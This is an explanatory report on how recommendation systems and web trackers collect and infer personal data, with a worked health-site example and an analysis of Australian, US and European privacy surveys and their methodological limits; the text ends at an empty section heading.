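# Public concern about covert tracking, data leakage and identity manipulation by recommendation systems

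## How recommendation systems collect and use personal data

A recommendation system is software that picks or ranks items for a person, such as posts, videos, songs, products or advertisements, by predicting how that person will respond to them. Facebook, TikTok, YouTube, Amazon and Netflix depend on such software because each has far more items than anyone could look through. The predictions need data about the person, mostly about their past behaviour. Personalisation means changing what people see according to data about them, and the stored and inferred facts a system uses to do this make up a person's profile.

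Public concern about recommendation systems centres on three worries. Covert tracking means recording people's activity without their knowledge or in ways they could not reasonably notice. Data leakage means that personal data reaches parties the person did not expect, by design, through carelessness or in a breach. Identity manipulation means influencing, without their consent, how people see or define themselves, either through the profile a company applies to them or through the content a system chooses for them. Judging these worries takes some knowledge of how the software works and where the data goes.

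### From behaviour to a ranked feed

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, outlines the process in *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, a public description it updated in June 2026. The software first gathers a pool of public posts. It then looks up signals, which are recorded facts about the posts and the user's past behaviour, and uses them to predict what the user would do with each post. It puts the posts with the best predictions at the top. Sometimes a model that uses less computing power narrows the pool first. For Facebook's Video tab, this model keeps about 1,000 videos, according to Meta's *Facebook Video AI system*.

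Meta estimates how long a person will look at a post, and whether they will like it, share it, take a screenshot of it or join a group. To predict sharing, its software uses a list of the posts the person shared in the past 180 days. To predict viewing time, it uses the number of seconds the person spent on each post, by topic. To predict replies to event invitations, it uses the approximate distance between the person and the venue. Users typed in hardly any of this information.

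X, formerly Twitter, has published code as well. The marketing news site PPC Land, in *X's algorithm source code drops*, dates the release to 20 January 2026, and the documentation that X (2026) updated in May sets out the arithmetic. A model reads the person's history of likes, replies and shares and estimates, for each candidate post, the probability of fifteen actions, among them liking, replying, lingering, blocking the author and reporting the post. The score is a weighted sum:

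score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

The system scores a post by multiplying the probability of each action by a weight and adding the results. Likes and shares have positive weights, and blocks and reports have negative ones. With invented weights of 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −50 for a block, a post with probabilities of 0.10, 0.01 and 0.001 for those actions scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.15. A more argumentative post with probabilities of 0.04, 0.03 and 0.002 scores 0.04 + 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.24 and ranks higher, although the user is less likely to like it and twice as likely to block its author. The company chooses the weights, and users cannot tell from the feed what they are.

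X's engineers also dropped their hand-written rules about relevance, and the model now infers it from each person's history. A profile therefore need not contain a readable entry such as "likes cycling". Part of it is an embedding, a list of numbers that would mean very little to the user. The model computes this list from the person's history and compares it with similar lists for posts.

After showing a feed, the system records how the user responds and uses that record to choose what to show next. Users can respond only to what the system showed them, so the record mixes their tastes with the system's earlier choices. This makes it hard to detect a preference shift, a change in what a user wants that the recommendations caused. In the data alone, such a shift can look the same as the system getting better at predicting what the user already wanted.

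### What people give, what companies observe and what they infer

In its *Guidelines 8/2020 on the targeting of social media users* (2020), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, sorts personal data by how a company came to have it. Provided data is what people knowingly give, such as their age or relationship status. Observed data is what companies record, such as the pages someone opens and the places they go. Inferred data is what companies guess from the other two, such as someone's interests, income bracket, mood, illnesses or sexual orientation.

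The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, ordered large social media and video companies to describe their practices. Its report, *Examining the Data Practices of Social Media and Video Streaming Services* (2024), covers 2019 and 2020. The companies' algorithms used account details, activity inside the app (sometimes including messages), activity elsewhere that advertisers reported, and purchased data sets. Some of the data concerned people without accounts, whose details the companies received when an acquaintance uploaded a contact list. Companies that took in outside data struggled to say what they held. Some could name only broad categories, while others produced spreadsheets with thousands of user attributes.

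The range of data collected has since grown. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) reports a policy change that covers what users type to Meta's AI assistant, its replies, and what other people tell it about them.

Inference makes consent especially difficult because companies can work out what people chose not to disclose. The FTC's staff pointed out that when someone leaves "marital status" blank, a company can still infer the answer and attach it to that person without their knowledge. These inferences are also often wrong. Cyphers and Gebhart, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, described behavioural advertising as often relying on sweeping generalisations. A wrong inference can still determine what someone sees, and the FTC's staff found that users generally had no way to correct one.

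### The tools of tracking

Much of the observed data comes from outside the app that uses it. *Tracking on the Web, Mobile and the Internet-of-Things* (Binns, 2022) adopts a definition of tracking from a working group of the web's standards body: collecting data about a person's activity across distinct contexts, and keeping, using or sharing that data outside the context where it arose. By this definition, a bookshop does not track visitors by logging what they browse on its own site, but a company does if it combines that log with the same visitors' searches elsewhere. Covert tracking, as defined above, also includes some recording inside a single app, such as the timing of each pause, if users could not reasonably notice it.

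Tracking is easy because a web page usually contains material from more than one company. When someone opens a page, the browser fetches the text and may then send dozens or hundreds of requests to other servers for fonts, videos, advertisements and code. Many of those servers belong to third parties, which are companies other than the site's owner. Each request includes the device's IP address (its current address on the network) and the browser type, and often the address of the page.

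A cookie is a short piece of text that a server gives a browser to store, and that the browser sends back with later requests to that server. A developer at Netscape, an early browser company, created it in 1994 so that sites could remember things like a shopping basket. Cookies also let third parties recognise a browser when they encounter it again. If one advertising company has code on the sites of a bookshop, a newspaper and a clinic, it can read the same cookie on all three. Safari and Firefox have since restricted third-party cookies, and trackers have moved towards other methods.

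A tracking pixel was originally an invisible image, one dot wide and one dot high, used only to trigger a request to a server. *PixelConfig* (Ghani, Vekaria and Shafiq, 2026) explains that the name now covers scripts that can report button clicks, page descriptions and details that people enter in forms. Phones have an advertising identifier, a number that apps from different companies can read and compare, though since 2021 Apple has required apps to ask permission first. Fingerprinting combines screen size, browser version, language and other settings until the combination is rare enough to single out a device. Because this method needs no stored number, the user has nothing to delete.

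Inside apps, third-party code that the developer included serves the same purpose as the pixel. A business can also report purchases from its own servers rather than through the user's device, so the transfer isn't visible in the browser. Meta's tool for this is the Conversions API, which iGeeksBlog's how-to guide *Meta has been tracking your activity across other apps and websites* lists alongside the pixel.

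### How the data reaches advertisers and brokers

Websites sell much of their advertising space by auction while the page loads, in a process Binns describes. An ad exchange broadcasts a bid request containing the page's address, details of the device and one or more identifiers that let bidders recognise the user. The request may also include the user's inferred gender, interests and location. Software acting for advertisers draws on further data about the person and places a bid. The winner's advertisement then appears, and the whole process takes milliseconds. Because the losing bidders also received the request, they too learn that this person visited the page.

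A data broker buys, combines and sells data about people it has no direct dealings with. Several of the platform companies that the FTC examined paid brokers and similar firms for personal data, and a few gave their suppliers a share of the advertising revenue.

A social network can earn money from a user's profile without handing it over. According to The Markup's *Facebook Is Receiving Sensitive Medical Information from Hospital Websites* (2022), websites that install Meta's pixel get, in exchange, statistics on their advertisements and tools for reaching people who have visited. An advertiser can also upload its customers' email addresses and pay to reach "lookalike" users who resemble them, without needing to know their names. A company can therefore be right, in a narrow sense, to deny selling personal data while making its money from the use of that data.

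### One symptom, followed through

Suppose that Ana reads about incontinence on a health site that carries Meta's pixel, in a browser where she has logged in to Facebook.

As the page loads, the pixel sends Meta the page's address and the address of the page Ana came from. The address often names the condition. Ghani and colleagues found that the pixel on healthline.com had rules for identifying visitors to pages whose addresses contained "urge-incontinence" and "infertility". If Ana clicks a button, the pixel can also send the button's label. On another health site, the researchers found tracked buttons labelled "schizophrenia" and "hiv". The site's owner learns that someone read the article. Ana sees the article and perhaps a cookie notice, but she would have to open her browser's developer tools to see the data being sent.

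Meta can also identify the reader. With the event, the browser sends Facebook's own cookies, one of which contains Ana's account number in plain text. If her browser blocks third-party cookies, the pixel can use a cookie set under the health site's own name, and a code that Facebook adds to outgoing links can tie a visit to her account. If she books an appointment and the site has switched on Meta's form matching, the pixel sends a hash of her email address, a code that is easy to compute from the address but hard to reverse. Hashing gives her little protection here, because Meta hashes its own users' details and compares the codes. Meta could receive the data even if she had no account, according to the privacy policy clause reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that monitors company policies.

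Meta might learn less about Ana than this, because it has placed some health sites under restrictions that shorten the page address to the site's name. Ghani and colleagues found these restrictions on about a third of the health sites they could examine for 2024, the last year of their data. They also found a hospital site whose pixel sent a hash of the full address despite the restrictions. Even if the restrictions worked, Meta would know that Ana visited the site, and the name of a specialist clinic can itself be revealing.

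When Ana opens Facebook that evening, outsiders cannot see what Meta has done with the event. The company may have filtered it out as sensitive, added her to an advertising audience, or used it as one signal among many. Meta already used businesses' reports to personalize her advertisements. In *Better Personalization and Changes to Controls for Your Activity From Other Businesses* (June 2026), it extended their use to the posts in the feed and the replies of its AI assistant, and said that it was collecting no new data to do so. Ana may then see an advertisement for a treatment, a post from a patients' group, or neither. Ghani and colleagues cite an audit in which every 100 health pages browsed brought 2.3 more health advertisements, which suggests a real link but a weak one for any single page. The health site can also pay to reach Ana as a past visitor without learning her name.

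The post may not reveal any connection to the article. Under the setting "Activity from other businesses", Ana can see which companies have shared data with her account and disconnect that data. Meta is withdrawing a separate, older setting, "Your activity off Meta technologies", and practivesecurity reproduced the notice to users in *Advisory*. The EFF had cautioned that the older setting limited how Meta used the data but did not necessarily stop its collection. Meta describes the remaining setting as a choice about use, too.

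If Ana pauses over the patients' group, that time counts as her activity on Facebook, and Meta lists viewing time by topic among its published signals. An interest that began as another company's data can thus become part of her own Facebook record, which a setting for other businesses' data would not cover.

### How the worries connect, and what consent would take

The tracking in Ana's case is covert if she could not reasonably have known that reading about her bladder would send a report to Facebook. It becomes leakage when information about her health reaches a company she never meant to tell, and more companies receive it if the site also auctions its advertising space. Identity manipulation would come later, if the feed used the profile built from this tracking to keep showing her content for sick people until she began to think of herself as one.

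Covert tracking, data leakage and identity manipulation can also occur separately. A breach can leak data without any recommendation. A feed might alter someone's self-image using only likes they gave knowingly, which stricter cookie rules would not prevent. Philosophers disagree over whether influence must stay hidden to count as manipulation. The European Data Protection Board warned that companies could infer a person's emotional state from their posts and time messages for when that person is most receptive. It added that a feeling of constant monitoring may discourage people from expressing themselves. The Board was describing what targeting makes possible and did not measure how often these effects occur.

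EU law requires consent to be freely given, specific and informed, which would mean something different at each step. For recording, the health site would have to ask before the pixel loads and explain that page addresses go to Meta. *Targeting of Social Media Users*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, notes that the EU's ePrivacy Directive applies to cookies and pixels, even though targeting in general can be based on either consent or a company's "legitimate interests". For matching, Ana would have to know that Meta may attach the visit to her account, even through a form she filled in for a doctor.

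Consent to inference is harder to obtain, because a platform cannot tell users exactly what it will infer before it does so. It would have to list the kinds of inference in advance, leave sensitive ones off unless users agree, and let users see and correct the results. Consent to data sharing would require naming the recipients, which is hard to do when data is broadcast to many bidders. Consent to personalised ranking would require a usable feed without it, since agreement means little if the only alternative is leaving. In its description of the Facebook feed, Meta suggests that people who want non-personalised content use the search box in the Feeds tab. FTC staff found that companies generally did not report seeking consent for algorithmic use of personal data, though the agency had not asked them about it directly. Only one company claimed to offer a comprehensive opt-out.

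Public worry, company data practices and the effects of recommendations each need a different kind of evidence. Surveys and interviews can establish how worried people are. Network traffic, source code and documents that regulators obtain can establish what companies do with data. To find out whether a feed changed what people want or how they see themselves, researchers would need an experiment, or something close to one, that compares similar people who saw different feeds. The traffic that Ghani and colleagues analysed can show that a browser sent an event to Meta's servers, but not whether the user minded or whether anything they saw afterwards changed them.

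## National surveys on hidden data collection and data sales

In March 2026, the Social Research Centre surveyed 1,504 Australian adults, nearly all of them online, about many of these concerns for the country's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC). The results appear in the OAIC's *Australian Community Attitudes to Privacy Survey 2026* (2026). In the United States, the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation, surveyed people about data privacy in 2019 and 2023, and about AI and personal information in 2026. Both countries are rich and mostly English-speaking, so these results cannot represent opinion in Europe, Asia, Africa or Latin America.

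The 2026 surveys in both countries used probability samples. Pew, for instance, picks home addresses at random from postal records and invites one adult from each household to join a panel that it surveys repeatedly. Random selection lets statisticians estimate how far a result may differ from the true figure by chance. This margin of error is roughly 2.5 percentage points either way for 1,504 people, and 1.6 points for the 5,119 people in Pew's February 2026 survey.

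### Concern, control and trust in Australia

The OAIC first asked, "Compared with 5 years ago, how concerned are you about your privacy now?" Of those who answered, 56% were much more concerned and 31% a little more concerned, 87% in total, while 12% felt about the same. Women were more likely than men to report a rise (90% against 83%). The question measures the change people remember but does not measure how concerned they are now. The 87% could include both people who went from indifferent to slightly uneasy and people who are now badly frightened.

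When asked how much real control they had over the collection and use of their personal information, 78% of respondents said they had very little or none, and only 2% said they had a great deal.

Trust depends heavily on who holds the data. In Australia, 4% of people considered data brokers trustworthy in how they protect and use personal information. The figure was also 4% for AI companies and 3% for social media companies, which 59% called very untrustworthy. It was 74% for health service providers and 68% for government agencies. Doctors and tax offices hold some of the most sensitive facts about a person, so the distrust can't be only a reaction to how much an organisation knows.

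The OAIC also asked respondents which data types on a list it would be fair and reasonable to give to particular kinds of organisation. While 85% said this of email addresses, only 8% said it of behavioural or psychological data about someone's interests, habits, likes and dislikes, and 7% of detailed tracking data, such as pages viewed, clicks and browsing across sites. Those last two categories cover much of what a recommendation system needs. The figures were only slightly higher for social media companies, at 10% for behavioural data and 9% for detailed tracking data.

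Far more people, 35%, thought it fair for an organisation to record how they use its own service. When a second question asked what feels excessive in most situations, 65% objected to detailed tracking and 36% to records of how they use a service. Australians thus seem to draw a line close to the definition Binns adopted, in which tracking begins when data leaves the context in which it arose. Views on health information follow the same pattern, since 88% thought it fair to give it to a health provider and 18% to a social media company.

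### Collection, secrecy, sale, breaches and AI training

Surveys often fold several grievances into the word "privacy". The OAIC's questions make it possible to pull some of them apart.

Data collection by itself bothers people least. Only 8% of Australians said it never feels acceptable. The rest accepted it under conditions, most often a clear and specific purpose (69%), a chance to opt in (68%) or a limit on collection to the minimum necessary (66%). Fewer (44%) cited trust in the organisation.

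When the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) asked what makes the handling of data unfair, the most common answer was not knowing how the information would be used or shared (81%). Fewer respondents chose collection out of proportion to its purpose (70%) or being unable to refuse (66%). In addition, 92% considered data scraping unfair or unreasonable. The OAIC's example of scraping was companies gathering people's photos from social media without their knowledge.

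Respondents objected most to the selling or trading of personal information and to online tracking, profiling and targeted advertising aimed at children, with 96% calling each unfair or unreasonable. The figure was 95% for tracking, profiling and advertising aimed at vulnerable people, such as gamblers pursued by a betting company. It was 94% for location tracking that a service does not need and 91% for advertising based on sensitive information such as health or ethnic origin.

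Respondents objected less to tracking and profiling adults for advertising with personal but not sensitive information, such as age or interests, than to the other practices on the list. This is also the most ordinary of the practices, and 30% considered it fair, up from 24% in 2023. Objection is strongest where the case involves a child, an illness or a sale. Those features are explicit in the questions, but in everyday advertising, as the case of Ana and the health site showed, nobody identifies which data are sensitive.

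Ninety-three percent of respondents considered it unfair to use personal information to train AI models. On a more specific question, 71% found it unacceptable, once a service had ended, to train AI on information that people had provided for it.

When asked to name the biggest privacy risks they face, Australians most often chose data breaches (82%), and 77% chose organisations failing to store information securely. Fewer chose AI systems using their information (69%), websites, apps and devices collecting it (68%) or organisations building a profile of them (59%). This question did not list data sales, and the question about which practices are fair did not include breaches, so the Australian results can't be used to compare concern about the two.

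*How Americans View Data Privacy* (McClain, Faverio and colleagues, 2023) reports a Pew survey of 5,101 US adults conducted in May 2023. Similar shares were very worried about companies selling their information without their knowledge (42%) and about people stealing their identity or personal information (38%), while 15% were very worried about the police monitoring what they do online. The question about sales specifies that the sale happens without people's knowledge, so it cannot separate those who object to the sale from those who object to not being told.

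### The American figures since 2019

Pew's earlier survey, of 4,272 adults in June 2019, found that 72% believed companies were tracking all, almost all or most of what they did online or on their phones (Auxier, Rainie and colleagues, 2019, *Americans and Privacy*). Another 19% thought companies tracked some of it. Although nine in ten therefore assumed that companies tracked them, 59% said they understood very little or nothing about what companies did with the data.

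Any survey about covert tracking is limited by what respondents know. People can report a suspicion or react to a practice that the questioner describes, but they cannot report worry about a particular tracking pixel or data broker they have never heard of. A high figure for "secret collection" measures dislike of the idea, and a low one could mean either that people don't know about the practice or that it doesn't worry them.

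Between 2019 and 2023, the share of people very or somewhat concerned about how companies use the data they collect barely changed, from 79% to 81%, a difference that could be due to chance. People also became more confused about data privacy. By 2023, 67% said they understood little or nothing about what companies did with their data, and 72% said the same about the laws protecting it, up from 63%. But the share who felt they had very little or no control over the data companies collect fell from 81% to 73%.

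In 2023, 76% of Americans had little or no trust that the leaders of social media companies would refrain from selling users' data without consent, including 46% who had no trust at all.

In *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), Pew asked whether increased use of AI would make people's personal information more or less secure, or would not make much difference. Of those surveyed, 71% expected less security, 3% more and 10% not much difference, while 16% were unsure. About half of Americans do not use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, and 54% of these non-users said concern about the use of their personal information was a major reason. Lack of interest was the most common major reason, at 60%.

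People who use chatbots are less wary, but a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults found that those who consult chatbots about health were split over whether they felt comfortable sharing personal health information with the chatbots (Pew Research Center, 2026). Meta already uses conversations with its own assistant for personalisation.

### Who worries more

Older Australians object more often to the collection of most types of data. Among those aged 65 and over, 82% were very concerned about organisations sending personal information overseas, compared with 58% of younger adults. Of the same group, 81% objected to the use of data for AI training after a service has ended, compared with 68% of everyone else.

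Older people were less suspicious on some questions, however. Those aged 65 and over were more likely to say that most organisations they deal with are open about their use of data (36% against 21%), and more likely than those aged 18 to 24 to think location data fair to provide (38% against 25%). Nearly half of Australians aged 18 to 34 agreed that protecting their data privacy is too much effort, compared with a third of those aged 50 and over. The sample had only 126 people aged 18 to 24, so a figure for that group alone could be off by nine percentage points or more by chance.

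Among American adults, those under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots (66%) and to expect AI to harm society (48%). These figures do not measure how these adults feel about their data.

In the United States, McClain and colleagues found that 67% of adults with at least some college education were sceptical that anything they did to manage their privacy online would make much difference, compared with 50% of those with a high-school education or less. Among people who had heard of AI, 87% of graduates expected companies to use it to analyse personal details in ways people would not be comfortable with, compared with 74% of the least educated group. Graduates were also more likely to expect that such uses could make life easier (74% compared with 52%). More educated people may be more likely to hold both expectations because they have heard more about what companies do.

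In 2023, 49% of Black adults and 47% of Hispanic adults were very worried about companies selling their information without their knowledge, compared with 38% of White adults. The gap was wider for identity theft, which about half of Black and Hispanic adults were very worried about, compared with about a third of White adults. Auxier and colleagues offer one likely reason. In 2019, 20% of Black adults reported that someone had taken over their email or social media account in the past year, about three times the rate among White adults.

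Party affiliation affects concern about government far more than concern about companies. Between 2019 and 2023, the share of Republicans concerned about the government's use of personal data rose from 63% to 77%, while the share of Democrats stayed at about 65%. A Republican was president in 2019 and a Democrat in 2023. By February 2026, with a Republican president again, the share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI had fallen over two years from 70% to 61% among Republicans and risen by 20 points to 74% among Democrats. The survey questions differ and there are only three data points, but the pattern is consistent with people distrusting a government run by the other party.

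Democrats and Republicans were closer in their opinions on companies. In 2023, 78% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans wanted more regulation of what companies can do with customers' data. In 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Gottfried and colleagues found no meaningful difference between the parties on this question two years earlier.

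### How wording moves the numbers

Survey respondents can mean different things by "concerned". Pew's headline figure of 81% combines people who are "very concerned" with those who are "somewhat concerned", and the second group may include people who rarely think about the issue. When questions ask about stronger concern, the share is about half as large. In 2019, about 40% of Americans were concerned "a lot" about what social media sites might know about them, and in 2023, 42% were "very worried" about secret sales of their data.

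The OAIC's surveys show how much question wording can affect the results. In 2023 it asked Australians whether they agreed that "Protecting my personal information is a major concern in my life", and 62% did. In 2026 it changed the statement to "Protecting my personal information is important to me", and 93% did. The OAIC advises caution when comparing the two figures. Far more people will call privacy important than will call it a major concern in their lives.

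Fewer people also cite privacy when they have to choose between considerations. Asked about privacy alone, 89% of Australians said that the protection of their personal information was important in choosing a product or service. But 33% included trust in an organisation to keep information secure when naming their top three considerations, compared with 63% for quality of service and 54% for price.

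Some of the OAIC's 2026 questions lean towards a critical answer. One asked how often data practices were "fair in real life, rather than just on paper", and 35% of respondents said they were mostly or always unfair, 53% said they were sometimes fair and sometimes unfair, and about 10% said they were usually fair. Another asked whether consent felt like a real choice "or just something you have to click to keep going", and 68% said it was rarely or never a real choice. This wording makes a cynical answer seem normal. It may well describe how most people experience cookie notices, but neutral wording might have produced a smaller majority.

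Adding detail to a survey question does not always change the answers much. In 2023, Pew asked half its sample about police surveillance during criminal investigations and asked the other half the same questions with the added detail that public safety was at risk. The answers differed only modestly. Split tests like this are the best way to find out whether wording matters, because random assignment makes the two groups similar apart from the questions they read.

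The order of questions and answers can also sway respondents. People tend to favour options near the top of a list on a screen, so Pew randomly reversed the order of "more secure" and "less secure" in its AI question. The OAIC included a check for order effects on some of its new questions. Neither precaution removes the effect of the survey's subject. The Australian questionnaire took about half an hour and dealt almost entirely with privacy, which gives people time to think of reasons to worry.

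When Auxier and colleagues asked Americans to describe in their own words what privacy meant to them, 28% mentioned other people or organisations learning about them and 26% mentioned control over who has access to their lives. Fewer mentioned third parties selling their information, or tracking and monitoring. The 96% of Australians who condemn data sales were responding to a practice that the OAIC had asked them about. Their objection is probably sincere, but it does not show that they were already thinking about data sales.

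### Which trends hold up

Pew's American trend is the firmer one because Pew asked the same standing panel the same questions in 2019 and 2023. It shows steady, high concern about companies and growing confusion. The 2026 question about AI has no earlier counterpart. Its 71% is not directly comparable to the 70% who in 2019 thought their personal data was less secure than five years before, because the earlier question was about the past rather than what AI will do.

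The Australian trend needs more care because the OAIC changed how it recruited respondents. In 2020 all respondents answered online, and 39% had been recruited by telephone. In 2023 all respondents came from an online research panel, which usually consists of volunteers. In 2026 the OAIC switched to the probability panel. The next table gives percentages for statements and ratings that the OAIC repeated in all three waves.

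| OAIC question | 2020 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology companies are trustworthy with personal data | 21 | 39 | 17 |
| Retailers are trustworthy | 24 | 30 | 10 |
| Social media companies are trustworthy | 11 | 14 | 3 |
| Government agencies are trustworthy | 51 | 67 | 68 |
| Very concerned about data going overseas | 56 | 41 | 63 |
| I have no choice but to accept what a service does with my data | 46 | 50 | 58 |
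| It is fair enough that I share some data to use a service | 58 | 55 | 47 |
| I feel in control of my data privacy | 34 | 32 | 20 |
| I want more control and choice | 87 | 84 | 87 |

Several rows shift sharply in 2023 and then reverse. Trust in technology companies rose from 21% in 2020 to 39% in 2023, then fell to 17% in 2026. Strong concern about overseas transfers fell by 15 points and then rose by 22. Public opinion could have swung this much, but it would be odd for Australians to relax soon after the huge data breaches at Optus, a phone company, and Medibank, a health insurer, in late 2022. The volunteers on the 2023 panel were probably less worried about companies than the public at large. If so, headline comparisons with 2023 exaggerate the change, and comparing 2020 with 2026 gives a better idea of it. Trust in technology companies fell by four points over that period.

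The rows that change in one direction through all three waves deserve more confidence. A growing share of respondents feel they have no choice but to accept a service's terms, and a shrinking share think it is fair to give some data in exchange for a service. Trust in social media companies was already very low in 2020. The desire for more control has remained steady and very high. The fall in respondents' sense of control is large and probably real, though most of it coincides with the last change of panel.

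Changes in the share of "don't know" answers can also distort comparisons between surveys. The OAIC asked whether people should have the right to object to practices such as the selling of their data while still using the service. Excluding "don't know" answers, support was about 92% or 93% in both 2020 and 2026. Including them, support rose from 77% to 92%, but 16% to 17% of respondents answered "don't know" to questions in this set in 2020, compared with only 1% in 2026. The increase came either from people who previously had no opinion or from a questionnaire or panel that made "don't know" answers less common.

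A new panel or a missing "don't know" option may also explain part of the rise in the share who call data sales unfair, from 87% in 2023 to 96% in 2026. Objections to tracking children, targeting vulnerable people, unneeded location tracking and advertising based on sensitive data all rose by seven points over the same period. Opinions on such different practices rarely change by the same amount, whereas a change in survey method would raise them all at once. The figures for all sixteen listed privacy risks also rose.

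Even so, the share of respondents who named AI's use of their information as a risk rose from 43% to 69%, the largest increase for any risk whose name stayed the same. AI products spread widely in those three years, so some of the increase probably reflects a real rise in concern.

The one risk that rose faster had a new label. In 2023 the OAIC listed it only as "credit reporting", which 19% chose. In 2026 it added an explanation, "businesses collecting and sharing my credit information", and 48% chose it. Answers to the trust question also shifted by 29 points after a label changed. The 2023 list included "credit reporting bodies", with Equifax, Illion and Experian as examples, and 33% thought them trustworthy. The 2026 list replaced this with "data brokers", described as companies that buy and sell consumer data, and 4% thought them trustworthy. The OAIC warns readers about both comparisons.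 The 4% is a sound measure of how Australians react to that description in 2026, but it does not show that trust in data brokers fell from 33%, because the 2023 survey did not measure it.

### Who answers, and who pays for the poll

People selected at random may still not take part, and Pew's February 2026 survey had a cumulative response rate of about 3%. That rate is the product of four others: 12% of people answered the recruitment surveys, 74% of those then invited to join the panel agreed, 40% of those who agreed were still active, and 87% of the panel members contacted for this survey replied.

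Pew weights its samples, counting some people's answers more heavily so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age, education, race, party and frequency of internet use. It cannot weight by privacy concern, because no census records it. People who most dislike handing over personal information may be the least willing to join a panel that stores their answers for years. If so, even the best surveys undercount the most worried people.

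Commercial polls have larger problems. PetaPixel's *40% of Americans Never Read The Data Privacy Policies They Sign* (2026) reports that 92% of 1,000 Americans polled by WhistleOut, a site that compares phone and internet plans, were concerned about the collection of data such as their browsing history and location. That is 11 points above Pew's 2023 figure for concern about companies, but without comparing the two polls' samples and questions, no one can tell whether the gap comes from opinion or method.

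In Ipsos' *Everyone is concerned about data privacy*, 73% of Americans felt they lacked control over companies' use of their data, the same share as in Pew's 2023 survey. But the two pollsters' results differed on understanding. In the Ipsos poll, 53% felt they understood how companies collect and use data about them, while two-thirds of Pew's respondents claimed little or no understanding. A person who knows that shops track purchases but knows nothing of bid requests or lookalike audiences could honestly give either answer, depending on the options offered.

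Cloaked (2026) published a poll of 1,009 adults about sharing personal data with AI platforms. The company sells tools that let people sign up for services without giving their real name, phone number or email address, and its write-up closes by recommending them. Millennials made up 52% of the sample and Baby Boomers only 7%, whereas a quarter of Pew's February 2026 respondents were 65 or older. In Australia, answers about AI training differed by 13 points between age groups, so the small share of older people in Cloaked's sample could make its results misleading, regardless of the company's commercial interest.

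## Surveys on recommendations that shape choices and preferences

People can object to a company recording which films they watch and still want it to suggest the next one. *Public attitudes towards algorithmic personalization and use of personal data online* (Kozyreva, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, 2021) asked about both. It surveyed slightly more than 1,000 people aged 18 to 65 in each of three countries, covering Germany in September 2019 and Great Britain and the United States that November. These were quota samples, in which the pollster looks for set numbers of people of each age, sex and so on instead of drawing names at random. As with Pew's samples, weighting cannot correct for any difference in attitudes to privacy between respondents and the wider population.

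Respondents rated three lists of items on a four-point scale from "not acceptable at all" to "very acceptable". The lists covered services that websites personalise, data that websites record (such as location history), and facts about a person that platforms might use for advertising.

| Item | Type | Germany | Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film and music recommendations | Service | 77 | 84 | 88 |
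| Shopping recommendations | Service | 77 | 82 | 89 |
| Search results | Service | 63 | 60 | 71 |
| Front pages of online newspapers | Service | 48 | 46 | 60 |
| Social media news feeds | Service | 43 | 49 | 62 |
| Political advertising | Service | 39 | 39 | 49 |
| Videos watched | Data | 44 | 52 | 62 |
| Purchase history | Data | 44 | 47 | 51 |
| Browsing and search history | Data | 37 | 42 | 47 |
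| Location history | Data | 31 | 43 | 45 |
| Whom the person contacts, and how often | Data | 23 | 34 | 40 |
| Political views | Information | 29 | 41 | 51 |
| Sexual orientation | Information | 29 | 38 | 49 |

The figures are the percentages of respondents who found each item acceptable. For some items, Kozyreva and colleagues reported the share who objected, so the table shows 100% minus that share, which may be off by one percentage point because of rounding.

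Large majorities in Germany, Britain and the United States accepted personalised entertainment and shopping. Most Americans also accepted personalised news, while Germans and Britons were split, with slightly more against it than for it. Personalised political advertising was the least accepted in all three countries, although about half of Americans had no objection to it. People seem to mind personalisation less when it affects which films they are shown than when it affects what they learn about public affairs.

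### The gap between the service and the data

In every country, people were more willing to accept the services than the data behind them, a difference Kozyreva and colleagues call an acceptability gap. They converted each person's ratings to numbers from 0 (not acceptable at all) to 1 (very acceptable) and averaged them for each list. Someone who rated every service "somewhat acceptable" (0.67) and every type of data "not very acceptable" (0.33) would have a gap of a third of the scale. The gap between median scores was about a quarter of the scale in Germany and a fifth in Great Britain. In the United States, it was a sixth for personal information and a fifth for data.

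Between 64% and 75% of respondents, depending on the country, rated services above both information and data on average. If people had rated all three alike apart from random variation, no more than about half would have shown this pattern, so the result reflects a real tendency. But the researchers counted any difference in the averages, however small, so these figures don't show that most people feel a sharp conflict.

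The averages also depend on which items the researchers put in each list. The gap would have been narrower if the list of services had included more political advertising or the list of data had included fewer intimate items. Comparing single items avoids this problem. In Germany, 77% accepted film and music recommendations and 44% accepted websites recording the videos people watch, so at least 33% must have accepted the recommendations but rejected the collection of data they obviously rely on. The same comparison gives at least 32% in Great Britain and 26% in the United States.

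Kozyreva and colleagues suggest that people may value both privacy and convenience, and may admit the conflict only when asked about each. They also suggest that many people don't know how much the services depend on data. Only 43% or 44% of respondents in each country thought that self-learning programs select what appears in social media news feeds. The term "recommender systems" was familiar to 12% of Britons and Americans, compared with 34% of Germans.

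But ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because the question about services told respondents that websites would "collect and use data about you and your past online activities" to personalise each service. Respondents who accepted film recommendations had just read that the site would use their history to make them. The question about data was whether services could "record and use" it, with no benefit named, while the question about personal information named advertising as the purpose. Some of the gap may therefore come from the wording, and a split test could show how much.

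### Agreement across the political spectrum

Respondents also placed themselves on a seven-point scale from left-wing to right-wing. In all three countries, people across the scale gave similar answers about services, information and data, and were about equally concerned about privacy. With about 1,000 people spread over seven points, each group averaged around 150, which gives a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The survey could therefore have missed modest differences, but it would have detected a divide as wide as those common in American politics.

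Age mattered more. Acceptance of all three declined with age, except among American men, for whom it rose slightly until about 40 and then fell. Kozyreva and colleagues argue that agreement across the political spectrum would help any government that wanted to restrict personalised political advertising. However, the fieldwork is seven years old and predates most people's experience of AI chatbots and of feeds made up mainly of strangers' videos.

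### Distrust and changed preferences in Germany

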